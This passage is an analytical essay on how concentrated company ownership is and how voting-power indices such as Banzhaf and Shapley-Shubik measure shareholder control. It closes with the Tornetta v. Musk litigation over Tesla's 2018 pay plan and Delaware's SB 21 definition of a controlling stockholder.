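By the 1990s electronic databases made it possible to study thousands of companies. Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer (1999) compared companies around the world using thresholds of 10 and 20 per cent. Marco Becht (2001) covered most companies on the two main American exchanges, and Yoser Gadhoum, Larry Lang and Leslie Young (2005) covered 3,607 American public companies. Clifford Holderness (2009) instead read the filings of 375 randomly chosen companies by hand. All their American data come from the mid-1990s, so little of the difference between their results is due to when the data were collected. The table gives the proportion of companies that had no shareholder at or above each threshold.

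| American companies | None with 5% | None with 10% | None with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Porta and co-authors, 20 largest | – | 80% | – |
| La Porta and co-authors, medium-sized | – | 50% | 90% |
| Gadhoum and co-authors, 500 largest | – | 61% | 86% |
| Gadhoum and co-authors, all 3,607 | – | 40% | 72% |
| Becht, New York Stock Exchange | 49% | 68% | – |
| Becht, NASDAQ | 42% | 54% | – |
| Holderness, random sample | 4% | – | – |

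Most of the 3,607 companies had a large shareholder if the threshold is 10 per cent, but nearly three-quarters had none if it is 20 per cent. The threshold matters less among the very largest companies, most of which had no large shareholder by either measure. It makes no difference for a company like the Pennsylvania Railroad of 1929.

Holderness called diffuse ownership in the United States a myth. In his sample, 96 per cent of companies had a shareholder with at least 5 per cent, and the largest holding in those companies averaged 26 per cent. A family was the largest holder in just over half of them.

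Cheffins and Bank first replied that size explains part of the disagreement. Small companies have more concentrated ownership, and the average company in Holderness's sample was worth only 1.1 billion dollars. But size cannot explain the gap between his results and Becht's. Holderness's companies were in effect a random selection from Becht's, and 44 per cent of Becht's had no 5 per cent holder, so one of the two must have measured ownership badly. Cheffins and Bank acknowledged that Holderness's reading of the filings may have been more accurate than a commercial database. A database that misses a filing makes a company's ownership look more dispersed than it is.

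Cheffins and Bank then cited data from Standard & Poor's (S&P), which compiles stock-market indices, as a sign that large holders were less common than Holderness implied. In 2004 S&P identified companies in which founders, directors, governments or other corporations held more than 10 per cent of the shares for strategic reasons. It found such holders in 21 per cent of the 500 large companies in its main index, 30 per cent of its 400 medium-sized companies and 36 per cent of its 600 small ones.

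The comparison does not refute Holderness's 96 per cent, because S&P left out investment institutions and used a 10 per cent line. A company whose only large shareholder was a pension fund with 7 per cent would count for Holderness but not for S&P. S&P's two indices of smaller companies also admitted only companies with at least half of their shares in public hands, which excluded many family firms. The S&P figures cast some doubt on his average of 26 per cent for the largest holding. If families had stakes of that size in about half of all listed companies, more such stakes should have appeared among the 1,000 medium-sized and small companies.

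### More recent figures, and other countries

Cheffins's figures, which run to 2016, show that few companies had an owner with enough votes to dictate the result. Of the 1,500 companies in a broad S&P index in 2016, 105, or 7 per cent, had a controlling shareholder. In 27 of these, one holder or group had at least 30 per cent of the votes, and in the other 78 control came from shares with unequal votes. Among the 100 largest American companies, 85 per cent had no shareholder with as much as 25 per cent.

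Holdings below that level had grown. Between 1980 and 2008 the proportion of public companies in which one investment institution owned at least 10 per cent rose from 12 to 30 per cent. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Scott Hirst (2017) examined the 20 largest American companies without a controlling shareholder. On average the five largest institutions owned 21 per cent of the shares and the twenty largest owned 33 per cent, about twelve times the proportion that the twenty largest holders owned of the Pennsylvania in 1929.

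Bebchuk and his co-authors concluded that ownership had become more concentrated since 1932. Cheffins objected that they had left out companies with a dominant shareholder. Such companies made up a majority of the 200 in 1929 but are rare among large companies now. He thought that counting every large company would probably show that ownership is more dispersed now than it was in 1929. Both claims can be true because dominant owners have become scarcer while the largest of the other shareholders, now mostly institutions, hold bigger stakes.

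The change matters for control only if those institutions vote together. In the mid-1990s the 25 largest institutions typically held a majority of the shares in a British public company, yet Bernard Black and John Coffee (1994) found that even the large holders were reluctant to intervene. Cheffins argued the same about American institutions, including index funds, and concluded that managers still had much of the freedom that Berle and Means described. A group of institutions with a third of the votes could remove a board far more easily than the Pennsylvania's top twenty shareholders could have, but it may not choose to.

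Scattered ownership is less common outside the United States and Britain. Gur Aminadav and Elias Papaioannou (2016) found that across public companies in 85 countries in 2012, the largest shareholder held 31.5 per cent on average. María Gutiérrez and Maribel Sáez Lacave (2018) compared large listed companies in 16 continental European countries in 2016 and found only three countries where most of the companies had no shareholder with 25 per cent or more. Lipartito and Morii put the worldwide share of widely held companies at about 36 per cent, with much higher proportions in the United States and Britain. Control by managers who own almost nothing is therefore common mainly in a few countries, and mostly among the largest companies there.

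A fixed threshold also misclassifies some companies, even with perfect data. A strict 20 per cent rule would have classified Standard Oil of Indiana as controlled by its management in the year Rockefeller removed its chairman. A 10 per cent rule gets that case right, but it also treats a 12 per cent holder as having control when a hostile rival owns 15. Any rule based only on the size of one holding will make such mistakes, because the power of a stake also depends on who owns the other shares and how many of them vote.

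## Sun Life and Liberty: calculating what a 22 per cent stake is worth

In the mid-1980s the largest shareholders of two British companies, the insurer Sun Life and the retailer Liberty, each had about 22 per cent of the votes. Sun Life's second-largest holder had only 3.5 per cent, while Liberty's had almost exactly as much as its largest. A fixed cut-off would ignore this difference and put the two companies in the same category. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), Dennis Leech, an economist at the University of Warwick, calculated how much each stake could do in a vote. He put the largest holder's share of the voting power at 98 per cent in Sun Life and 20 per cent in Liberty.

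| | Sun Life | Liberty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest holding | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| Second-largest | 3.5% | 22.6% |
| Third-largest | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Tenth-largest | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| *Largest holder's power, by four measures:* | | |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 98.1% | 20.3% |
| Non-normalised Banzhaf index | 99.96% | 50.1% |
| Degree of control | 99.98% | 75.1% |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 28.3% | 24.8% |

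The four measures use the same lists of shareholders, but the gap between the two companies ranges from less than 4 percentage points to 78, depending on the measure. Which measure to believe depends on how the other shareholders are likely to vote.

### Counting the votes that decide a result

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures how often a holder's votes would change the result. Calculating it means listing every way the other shareholders could vote for or against a proposal, counting the cases in which the proposal passes with the holder's support and fails without it, and dividing by the total number of cases.

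*Shareholder Voting Power and Ownership Control of Companies* (Leech, 2002) uses the example of a company with three shareholders, who hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the shares. The two large holders can vote in four ways. If they agree, the small holder makes no difference, and if they disagree, the small holder decides. They disagree in two of the four cases, so the 2 per cent holder has an index of one half. Each of the 49 per cent holders also decides the result only when the other two disagree, so all three have the same power.

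His other example has one holder with 30 per cent and 70 holders with 1 per cent each. The large holder decides the result whenever between 21 and 50 of the small ones vote in favour, which happens in more than 99.9 per cent of possible cases. A small holder decides the result in about one case in 7,300. The large holder has 30 times as many votes as a small one but is more than 7,000 times as likely to decide the result.

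These figures are non-normalised, so each is the proportion of cases in which one holder decides. The normalised index divides each holder's figure by the total for all holders, so that the results add up to 100 per cent. In Liberty, the largest and second-largest holders could each decide half of all votes, and the third could decide 28 per cent. Normalising reduces the largest holder's figure from 50 per cent to 20 per cent.

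The difference is even wider at Bulgin, another company in Leech's data, where the two largest holders had 31 and 22 per cent. The largest could decide the outcome of 86 per cent of votes, but its normalised index was 37 per cent. Leech used the non-normalised index in his later work on control. He followed the sociologist James Coleman, who argued in 1971 that power over a group's decisions is not a fixed quantity shared among its members.

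Confusing the two versions of the Banzhaf index can lead to odd conclusions. Philippine law limits foreign ownership in some industries, and Geronimo (2017), in *De Facto Control*, proposed the index as a better test of foreign control than a count of shares. In his example, three people own 50, 49 and 1 per cent of a company, and a proposal needs 51 per cent to pass. The 1 per cent holder decides the result in one of the four ways the other two can vote, so Geronimo concluded that a foreigner holding that 1 per cent would exceed a 20 per cent limit. But the three holders' indices are 75, 25 and 25 per cent. These add up to 125, so the 25 per cent is a chance of deciding a vote, not a share of control. The 1 per cent holder's normalised index is 20 per cent, exactly at the limit.

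### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a rival measure in 1954. If shareholders come out in favour of a proposal one at a time, one of them will bring the total past half of the votes. A holder's Shapley-Shubik index is the proportion of all possible orders in which that holder does so.

A holder with 22 per cent faces thousands of tiny shareholders who own the other 78. The large holder is equally likely to come at any point in the queue, and it completes the majority if the shareholders ahead of it have between 28 and 50 per cent of the votes. That range is 22 points wide out of a possible 78, so the index is 22/78, or 28 per cent, which is Leech's figure for Sun Life. The index for any single large holder among tiny ones is w/(1−w), where w is its share of the votes. A holder with 40 per cent has an index of 67 per cent, and the index reaches 90 per cent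 only when the stake is above 47.

Coleman objected to the theory behind this calculation. Shapley and Shubik had adapted a model of bargaining in which the winners divide a prize among themselves. When shareholders vote to replace a company's managers, there is no prize to divide, because if profits rise, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares, including those who voted the other way. Coleman also saw no good reason for the index's weighting. Because it counts orders of arrival, it gives a particular group with very few or very many members much more weight than one of middling size.

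To find out which index fitted what people already knew about control, Leech drew up criteria from Berle and Means's case studies, the London Stock Exchange's definition of a controlling holding (30 per cent) and the 20 per cent line that many researchers use. The largest holder's index should be close to 100 per cent almost always when its stake is above 30 per cent, often when it is between 20 and 30, sometimes when it is between 15 and 20, and virtually never when it is below 15.

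Leech applied both indices to 444 British companies that had no majority shareholder. A commercial service had gone through their share registers in 1985 and 1986 and listed every holding above 0.25 per cent. Leech and a co-author, J. Leahy, combined the holdings of family members and traced shares in nominee accounts to their owners where they could. In the median company, the listed holdings covered 66 per cent of the votes. For the rest, Leech considered two extremes, assuming either that every unlisted holder had 0.25 per cent or that the unlisted shares belonged to infinitely many, infinitely small holders. The table uses the 0.25 per cent assumption and the normalised Banzhaf index.

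| Largest holding | Companies | Median Shapley-Shubik | Median Banzhaf | Companies with Shapley-Shubik above 90% | Companies with Banzhaf above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 72% | 100% | 3 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 50% | 85% | 0 | 14 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 30% | 37% | 0 | 7 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 21% | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 9% | 9% | 0 | 0 |

Leech rejected the Shapley-Shubik index because it almost never came close to 100 per cent, even for holders with more than 40 per cent of the votes. It also barely distinguished Sun Life from Liberty. He found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

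That verdict on the Banzhaf index was generous. He had asked for an index above 90 per cent "almost always" in the 30 to 40 per cent group and "often" in the 20 to 30 per cent group, but only 14 of the 30 companies in the first group and 7 of the 85 in the second had one. Rival holders explain some of the shortfall, since the second-largest shareholder had at least 10 per cent in 47 of those 85 companies. In some companies the normalised index also depends heavily on the assumption made about unlisted shares. At Berisford, where the largest holder had 5.8 per cent, the index was 8 per cent on one assumption and 53 per cent on the other. The non-normalised index hardly depends on that assumption in most companies, which is another reason to prefer it.

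The criteria came from expert opinion, and the 20 per cent line goes back to Berle and Means's rough judgment. Leech did not use records of actual votes because a powerful shareholder often gets its way in private, without a vote. As a result, his test could only show which index agreed better with accepted ideas about control.

Not all legal scholars have followed him. Ofir (2024), in *Controlling non-controlling shareholders*, recommended a test based on the Shapley-Shubik index to help courts decide when a minority shareholder has effective control. She argued that the test is simple, objective and usable with any pattern of ownership. For Sun Life's largest holder, the Shapley-Shubik index gives 28 per cent and the non-normalised Banzhaf index gives nearly 100 per cent.

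### The degree of control

In 1983 Leech and John Cubbin proposed a measure that is easier to work out by hand, the degree of control. It is the probability that a bloc's side wins if all other holders vote independently and at random. A bloc whose votes make no difference is still on the winning side half the time, so the measure runs from 50 to 100 per cent. It uses the same model as the Banzhaf index, and the non-normalised Banzhaf index equals twice the degree of control minus one. In Liberty, an index of 50 per cent means the largest holder would be on the winning side in 75 per cent of votes.

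Let w be the bloc's share of the votes, and let h₁, h₂, h₃, … be the shares of the other holders. M, the others' net margin for the bloc, is the sum of their shares, counted as positive for holders who vote with the bloc and negative for those who vote against it. The bloc wins if w + M is greater than zero.

Each of the others is as likely to support the bloc as to oppose it, so M is zero on average. A holder with share h adds either +h or −h, so its contribution to the variance (the average squared distance from zero) is h². Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of M is

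H = h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + …

and its standard deviation, the typical size of M, is √H. If there are many other holders and none of them is very large, M closely follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The bloc loses only if M falls more than w below zero, so

degree of control ≈ Φ(w/√H)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its average. Leech set out this approximation in *Minority Control* (1999), a preliminary working paper.

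Suppose that a bloc has 10 per cent of the votes and that the others share the remaining 90 per cent equally.

| Other holders | Share of each | √H | w/√H | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 90 | 1% | 0.095 | 1.05 | 85% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 3.33 | 99.96% |

With nine others, the bloc is one of ten equal shareholders, and each wins 63 per cent of the time. With 900 others, the same 10 per cent wins almost every time, because the random votes of 900 people cancel out much more thoroughly than those of nine.

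Because H is a sum of squares, one large rival adds far more to it than many small holders with the same total votes. A holder with 10 per cent adds 0.01 to H, while ten holders with 1 per cent each add 0.001 together. Liberty's second-largest shareholder added 0.051, roughly ten times as much as all of Sun Life's shareholders except the largest combined. The normal approximation is also less accurate when there is such a rival. It gives Liberty's largest holder a degree of control of around 80 per cent, while the full calculation gives 75 per cent.

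Some shareholders with stakes well below 20 per cent had a high degree of control. At Ranks Hovis McDougall the largest shareholder had 14.9 per cent, about the same as Rockefeller at Standard Oil of Indiana, and the next had 3.7 per cent. Leech's index for the largest shareholder was 91 per cent, which implies a degree of control of nearly 96 per cent. At International Signal and Control, a shareholder with 16.3 per cent and no rival above 3.2 per cent had a degree of control of more than 99 per cent. But at United Spring and Steel, the three largest shareholders had 12.3, 10.9 and 9.8 per cent, and the largest had a degree of control of only 75 per cent. Liberty's largest shareholder had the same degree of control, with a stake nearly twice as large.

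### The square-root rule

The formula can also be run in reverse, to find the smallest bloc that wins 95 per cent of the time. Φ reaches 0.95 when w/√H is 1.645. If n other voters share the remaining votes equally, √H is (1−w)/√n, and the bloc needs

w = 1.645 / (√n + 1.645)

| Other voters | Bloc needed to win 95% of the time | Size of the bloc if everyone else has one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | about 16 votes |
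| 1,000 | 4.9% | about 52 votes |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | about 165 votes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16% | about 1,645 votes |

The number of votes the bloc needs grows with the square root of the number of other voters, so the share it needs shrinks by about the same factor. If 10,000 people each toss a coin to decide how to vote, the two sides will typically differ by about 100 votes. A bloc of 165, less than 2 per cent of the electorate, is usually enough to decide the result.

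In *Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance*, Leech (2001) credited the non-normalised index to *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*, a neglected 1946 article by the geneticist Lionel Penrose that appeared nearly twenty years before Banzhaf's work. The square-root rule comes from the same article. Penrose measured a voter's power by how far their chance of being on the winning side exceeded one half, which is the degree of control minus 50 per cent. He found that a single voter's power falls with the square root of the number of people voting. One person among 100 others decides the result about 8 per cent of the time, and one among 10,000 others about 0.8 per cent. A hundredfold increase in the number of voters makes each of them a tenth as powerful, so a group that votes together gains on the rest as the electorate grows.

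The rule seems to explain how a holder with a few per cent of the votes could run a giant company, but it assumes that each other shareholder is equally likely to vote with or against the bloc, independently of the rest. Leech called this a mathematical convenience and did not claim that shareholders really vote this way. The index was meant to measure only the power that comes from the distribution of votes, before anyone knows what the vote is about.

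He thought the model a reasonable approximation for decisions whose consequences nobody could foresee, such as a choice between rival bids offering different mixtures of cash and shares, or between two board candidates with similar records. He accepted that it did not apply where shareholders all agreed, or where a large holder wanted to enrich itself at the others' expense. Many real contests fall between these cases, because the shareholders are uncertain but read the same newspapers and get some of the same advice.

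### When the other voters move together

A common swing is a movement of many voters in the same direction because they share news, advice or opinions. Suppose that a common swing before each vote changes the other voters' chance of supporting the bloc. The chance still averages 50 per cent but varies from vote to vote with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. It may be 53 per cent for each of them in one vote and 44 per cent in another.

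The random part of the vote still cancels out as the number of voters grows, but the swing does not, because it pushes everyone the same way. A 5-point swing moves the margin between the two sides by 10 points, since every vote that leaves one side joins the other. The others' net margin therefore has a standard deviation of at least 0.1 × (1−w), however many of them there are. To win 95 per cent of the time, the bloc needs 1.645 times that, so w is about 14 per cent with 10,000 voters or a million. With 100 voters it is about 19 per cent, because the random part still matters.

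| Standard deviation of the common swing | Bloc needed to win 95% of the time, with a very large number of voters |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 0% |
| 1 point | 3% |
| 2 points | 6% |
| 5 points | 14% |
| 10 points | 25% |

With a 5-point swing, a million voters are no easier to control than 100 independent ones. Even a 1-point swing raises the bloc needed to control a million voters from 0.16 per cent to about 3 per cent, so a small swing makes the square-root rule very inaccurate for large electorates.

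The Shapley-Shubik index assumes an extreme common swing. Its formula is equivalent to drawing one number at random between 0 and 100 per cent and using it as everyone's chance of voting in favour. The resulting swing has a standard deviation of 29 points, and a bloc needs 47 per cent to win 95 per cent of the time. The two indices therefore differ mainly in how closely they assume the other voters move together. A pure Banzhaf calculation leaves out shared opinion, while the Shapley-Shubik index assumes so much of it that few minority holders look secure. Leech's preference for Banzhaf is reasonable if small shareholders decide more or less separately, but less so the more they rely on the same information.

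The Standard Oil contest is evidence that shared opinion matters. Rockefeller won about 59 per cent of the votes that other people cast. If the company's 58,000 shareholders had owned equal amounts and voted at random, the result would almost always have been within 1 point of an even split. Some holders had large blocks, which makes a lopsided result more likely by chance, but the newspapers and Rockefeller's letters are a better explanation. The contest shows that a departure of nearly 9 points from an even split can happen, but one contest cannot show how large such departures usually are.

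Common swings affect large stakes least. A rough estimate from the list of Sun Life's shareholders suggests that a 5-point swing would lower the largest holder's degree of control from 99.98 per cent to between 98 and 99, and a 10-point swing to about 90. Control of the Pennsylvania Railroad would be much more sensitive, because its directors together owned at most 0.7 per cent. Given the stakes of the twenty largest holders, the formula gives the directors a degree of control of up to 85 per cent if they had voted their own shares together and everyone else had voted at random. A 5-point swing lowers this to 53 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. Leech's method can therefore support the claim that a 22 per cent holder has working control of a company like Sun Life, but it is a poor guide to what a fraction of 1 per cent can do.

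### When the other voters lean against the bloc

Swings go both ways and help the bloc as often as they hurt it. A steady lean against the bloc is a different problem. If the others split 60 to 40 against it, a bloc with w of the votes wins only if

w + 0.4 × (1−w) > 0.5

which requires more than 16.7 per cent. This threshold does not depend on the number of voters. Adding more of them only makes a 60 to 40 split more certain, so a bloc of 10 per cent that would win almost every vote against 900 undecided holders would lose almost every vote against 900 who leaned the other way.

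| Others' split, against and for the bloc | Bloc must exceed |
|---|---|
| 55–45 | 9.1% |
| 60–40 | 16.7% |
| 70–30 | 28.6% |
| 80–20 | 37.5% |

Leans and swings can also occur together. If the others are 60 to 40 against the bloc on average, with a 5-point swing, the bloc needs about 27 per cent to win 95 per cent of the time. Sun Life's largest holder, with 22 per cent, would then usually win but could no longer rely on winning.

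In most companies the other shareholders tend to vote with the board, whose proxy cards bring in most of the votes. If they backed it as strongly as shareholders backed directors on average in 2025, with 91.8 per cent of votes, a challenger would need to hold more than 45 per cent of the votes to win. Contested elections are presumably much closer, since most of those directors had no opponent. The index ignores this tendency, so Leech's calculations for the most widely held companies show how much voting power the shares carry but not who runs the company.

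Low turnout also reduces the bloc needed against leans and swings. Leech assumed that every shareholder votes. He thought this unrealistic but pointed out that it biases the results against finding powerful shareholders. If half of the others stay away, the bloc needed to beat a 60 to 40 lean falls from 16.7 per cent of all the votes to 9.1 per cent. The bloc needed to withstand a 5-point swing falls from 14 per cent to under 8. Against 100 independent voters the reduction is smaller, from 14 to about 10 per cent, because random votes cancel one another out less fully when there are fewer voters. An open fight like the one at Standard Oil takes away much of the bloc's advantage from low turnout.

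### Combining the largest holders

Few of the 444 companies had a single shareholder who could dominate on Leech's measure, so he tested what would happen if the largest few voted together. For each company he combined the two largest holdings, then the three largest and so on, and recalculated the non-normalised index for each bloc. An index of 99 per cent corresponds to a degree of control of 99.5 per cent.

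| Largest holders in the bloc | Companies where the bloc's index exceeds 99% | Companies where it exceeds 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 50.7% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 46.6% |
| 5 | 89.9% | 59.2% |
| 6 | 97.3% | 75.0% |

Combining shareholders helps the bloc by increasing its own share and lowering H, which falls because the largest remaining rivals have joined the bloc. The effect would be especially strong at Liberty, where a pact between the two largest shareholders would give them 45 per cent and leave nobody else with more than 9 per cent.

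The top five shareholders passed the stricter test in 59 per cent of companies. In about two-fifths of those companies they had more than half of the votes, so they could not lose whatever the others did. In the rest they controlled the company, on this measure, with a minority of the votes.

The result does not depend much on the assumption of random voting. In 53.5 per cent of all the companies, the top five passed the stricter test and also held at least 30 per cent of the votes, which is enough to win at least 95 per cent of the time even against a 60 to 40 lean with a 5-point swing. A cut-off of 99.99 per cent is only as demanding as the model behind it. In another 5.6 per cent of companies, the top five passed with between 20 and 30 per cent, and some of those blocs would have won less reliably against the same opposition.

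The weaker assumption is that the top five would vote together. Leech put "controlling" in quotation marks when he described these blocs, because he had formed them simply by adding shareholdings together. In the data, he combined only relatives and others with close links to the same company. Many of the remaining holders were investment institutions, which he thought often preferred influence to control. A controlling stake could leave them badly diversified and give them inside information that stopped them from trading, and most also disliked the publicity.

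An institution that wants influence may still join the others for a single vote on a failing chief executive. But members of a bloc formed for one vote can leave, unlike those of a permanent bloc. If one of the five joins the other side, the bloc loses that holder's votes and its rival gains them, and both changes lower the bloc's chance of winning.

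## Tesla: a court asks whether 22 per cent is control

In January 2018 Elon Musk owned about 21.9 per cent of the car maker Tesla, nearly the same stake as the largest shareholders of Sun Life and Liberty. That month Tesla's board agreed to give him share options that could be worth 55.8 billion dollars. Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, and argued that Musk had controlled the board when it approved the deal. Leech's method would have compared Musk's stake with the other holdings, but the judge gave more weight to his jobs, his ties to the directors and the company's dependence on him.

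### Why control mattered to the case

Delaware judges rarely question what a board pays its chief executive. They look much harder at a deal between a company and the person who controls it, because the directors bargaining for the company may depend on that person. In such a case the defendants normally have to prove "entire fairness", which means that both the bargaining and the price were fair to the other shareholders.

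Tesla's plan divided the options into twelve parts, each covering 1 per cent of the company's shares. Musk earned a part when Tesla's market value rose by another 50 billion dollars and the company also met a target for revenue or profit. If he earned all twelve, his stake would rise to at most 28.3 per cent. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, the judge, Kathaleen McCormick (2024), wrote that the plan was 250 times the size of the median award to comparable executives.

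Anyone with a majority of the votes controls a company automatically. If a shareholder had less than a majority, a plaintiff could prove either general control, which is practical power over the company much like a majority owner's, or transaction-specific control, which is power over the board in a single decision. Tornetta argued both. McCormick ruled only on the second and concluded that Musk controlled Tesla "at least as to this transaction".

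### What the votes were worth

Using assumptions from a colleague's earlier opinion, the judge first estimated that Musk would win an ordinary vote if about one in three of the other shares went his way, while an opponent would need about 71 per cent of them. At a turnout of 80 per cent, the exact figures are 31 and 69 per cent. Tesla also required more than a simple majority to change some of its bylaws, or internal rules. McCormick calculated that Musk could block such a change with the support of fewer than a tenth of the other shareholders, and noted that he had done so twice.

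Musk's own shares did not count towards approval of the pay plan, because the board had made it conditional on a majority of the shares that neither he nor his brother Kimbal, also a director, owned. In March 2018, 73 per cent of the votes from those shares favoured the plan. Measured by an index of voting power, Musk's influence over that ballot would have been zero.

Musk's influence came before the vote, when the directors decided what shareholders would vote on. McCormick also held that the shareholders had not known enough for their approval to help the defendants. Tesla's proxy statement, which explains the items on the ballot, had described the pay committee's directors as independent and left out Musk's role in setting the terms of his pay.

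### Power that did not come from shares

Musk was Tesla's chief executive and chairman, and people treated him as its founder although he had joined as an early investor. He wrote its long-term strategy, approved its financial plans and decided which senior executives to hire and fire. McCormick also found that he had acted without the board. In 2021 he gave himself the title "Technoking" before consulting the directors, and after buying Twitter in 2022 he asked about 50 Tesla engineers to help him evaluate its staff. Both incidents came at least three years after the pay deal, so they are better evidence of how Musk ran Tesla in general than of what its directors felt in January 2018.

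She also drew on the idea of a "superstar CEO", a chief executive whom directors and investors believe, rightly or wrongly, to be uniquely valuable to the company. Directors who believe this will hesitate to refuse the chief executive anything, including money, because they expect the company to suffer if he leaves. This power has no fixed relation to the number of shares he owns.

The board had nine members, one of them on leave. Two of the other eight were Elon Musk and his brother Kimbal. Antonio Gracias held interests worth more than 1 billion dollars in companies that Musk controlled, and their families took holidays together. James Murdoch was an old friend, whom the brothers and Gracias had recruited to the board on one of these trips. McCormick concluded that these four, half of the active board, could not act independently of Musk.

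The evidence on the other four was more mixed. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had at least 75 million dollars in Musk's other companies. Robyn Denholm called her earnings as a Tesla director life-changing, and Brad Buss owed much of his wealth to his Tesla board pay. Linda Johnson Rice had no compromising ties. The Musk brothers took no part in the board's vote on the plan, and the remaining six directors approved it unanimously. Johnson Rice's vote suggests that ties alone don't explain the result.

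### How the directors bargained

The judge therefore relied heavily on what the directors had done. In April 2017 Musk telephoned Ehrenpreis and proposed the size and structure of the plan. The committee did not seriously consider any other proposal until November, when Musk lowered his own request. He revised it again on 1 December, and described that proposal as "me negotiating against myself". Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel and a main go-between, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Musk set the timetable or made late changes before six of the ten meetings on the plan. The committee did not commission the usual comparison with pay at similar companies. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things."

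The board worried that Musk would neglect Tesla for his other companies, such as the rocket maker SpaceX, but nobody asked him to commit a minimum amount of time. Maron explained that asking would have been "like saying goodbye to Elon". Rockefeller had to collect 4 million other people's votes to remove a chairman, but Musk got his terms without threatening anybody's seat, because the directors feared losing him. That fear gave him power even though, as McCormick found, he had no intention of leaving.

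The directors may instead have gone along with Musk because they thought the plan was good for Tesla, and most of the other shareholders agreed with them. Tesla held a second vote in June 2024 and sent shareholders the full text of the ruling against it. Holders of a majority of the shares present, leaving out holders with a personal interest in the result, backed the plan again. McCormick refused to change her judgment because the vote had come after the trial and she found the new documents misleading too.

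The second vote is good evidence that Musk's support among the other owners did not depend entirely on their ignorance of how the board had behaved. It is weaker evidence of what they would have accepted in 2018, because by 2024 Musk had met every target and Tesla had warned that a replacement plan could bring an accounting charge of more than 25 billion dollars.

Musk did lose a position under pressure from outside the company. In September 2018 he settled fraud charges the SEC had brought over one of his tweets, and agreed to step down as chairman. Kimbal suggested Denholm as the successor. She declined at first but accepted after Musk asked her to reconsider, so he kept some say over who replaced him.

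### What the Supreme Court decided

McCormick cancelled the entire plan. On 19 December 2025, the five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court restored it in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. They reasoned that a court can cancel a contract only if it can put both sides back roughly where they started, and nobody could give Musk back six years of work. In their view, the rise in the value of the shares he already owned was not payment for that work. They also held that Tornetta had to prove he was entitled to some other remedy, and that McCormick had been wrong to expect the defendants to propose one.

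The justices neither approved nor rejected the trial judge McCormick's finding that Musk had controlled Tesla. The defendants had asked them to overturn it, but the justices wrote that they had "varying views" on whether the defendants were liable and decided the case on a narrower ground on which they agreed. They awarded Tornetta nominal damages of one dollar, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025).

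### Delaware's one-third floor

By then Delaware had changed its law. Musk had responded to the 2024 ruling by urging companies to leave the state, and Tesla moved its legal home to Texas. In March 2025 the legislature enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), partly to persuade other companies to stay.

SB 21 defines a controlling stockholder in three ways. The first is holding a majority of the votes, and the second is having a right, by contract for example, to choose directors who make up a majority of the board. The third applies to a minority holder without such a right. According to a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker, that holder needs at least one third of the votes and managerial authority over the company, which together must amount to the same power as a majority. With 21.9 per cent of the votes and no right to choose a majority of the board, Musk would fall outside the definition, however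 much influence a judge thought he had over the directors.

Lawyers disagree about how widely the definition applies. On a narrow reading, it covers only the statute's procedures for protecting a conflicted deal from challenge, and judges may still use their older test of control elsewhere. A writer on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) found that reading astonishing.

Other laws and practices use lower figures. The table shows how each level would work in a vote with 80 per cent turnout if the holder votes every share.

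| Stake | Where the figure comes from | Part of the others' votes the holder needs | Part an opponent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Common limit in companies' takeover defences | 38% | 62% |
| 20% | Presumed control in Delaware's takeover law | 33% | 67% |
| 21.9% | Musk in January 2018 | 31% | 69% |
| 25% | Presumed control in the federal utility law of 1935 | 27% | 73% |
| 28.3% | Musk's maximum under the 2018 plan | 23% | 77% |
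| 33.3% | SB 21's floor | 14% | 86% |

The takeover defences in the first row are rights plans, or "poison pills", which heavily dilute the holding of anyone who buys more than a set percentage of the shares. McCormick noted that the original plan took effect at 20 per cent and that companies now routinely set the limit at 15 or lower. Boards have an interest in keeping strong shareholders out, so they probably set the limit cautiously low. Even so, the people most exposed to a large shareholder begin to worry at less than half the stake that SB 21 requires before a court can call that shareholder a controller.

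A holder who runs the company and has a third of the votes rarely loses. If turnout falls to two thirds, that holder casts half of the votes.

### The case against a fixed line

Laster (2025), in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, argued that American courts had judged minority control on all the facts for more than a century. He began with a 1912 decision in which the Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railway controlled the Southern Pacific. Union Pacific had first bought 37.5 per cent of the shares and later held 46 per cent, and its dominant figure, E. H. Harriman, had become president of the Southern Pacific. In *Slattery* (1937) and *Rochester Telephone* (1939) the justices rejected the idea that control requires at least a third of the shares. Laster traced the stricter approach in Delaware to two decisions of 2006.

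People in business had put the figure even lower. Laster quoted a 1927 manual, which reported that Harriman had admitted 20 per cent of a railway's stock was enough for absolute control. The manual also cited an investment bank's view that 15 or 20 per cent "in friendly hands" would ordinarily be enough if the other shares were scattered.

This history is strong evidence against the critics' claim that the flexible approach was a recent invention. It is weaker evidence that small stakes often give control, since Union Pacific's stake would have met the one-third minimum. Laster also has a personal connection to the dispute, because the legislature cut back his own court's approach and he wrote the earlier opinion from which McCormick took her voting arithmetic.

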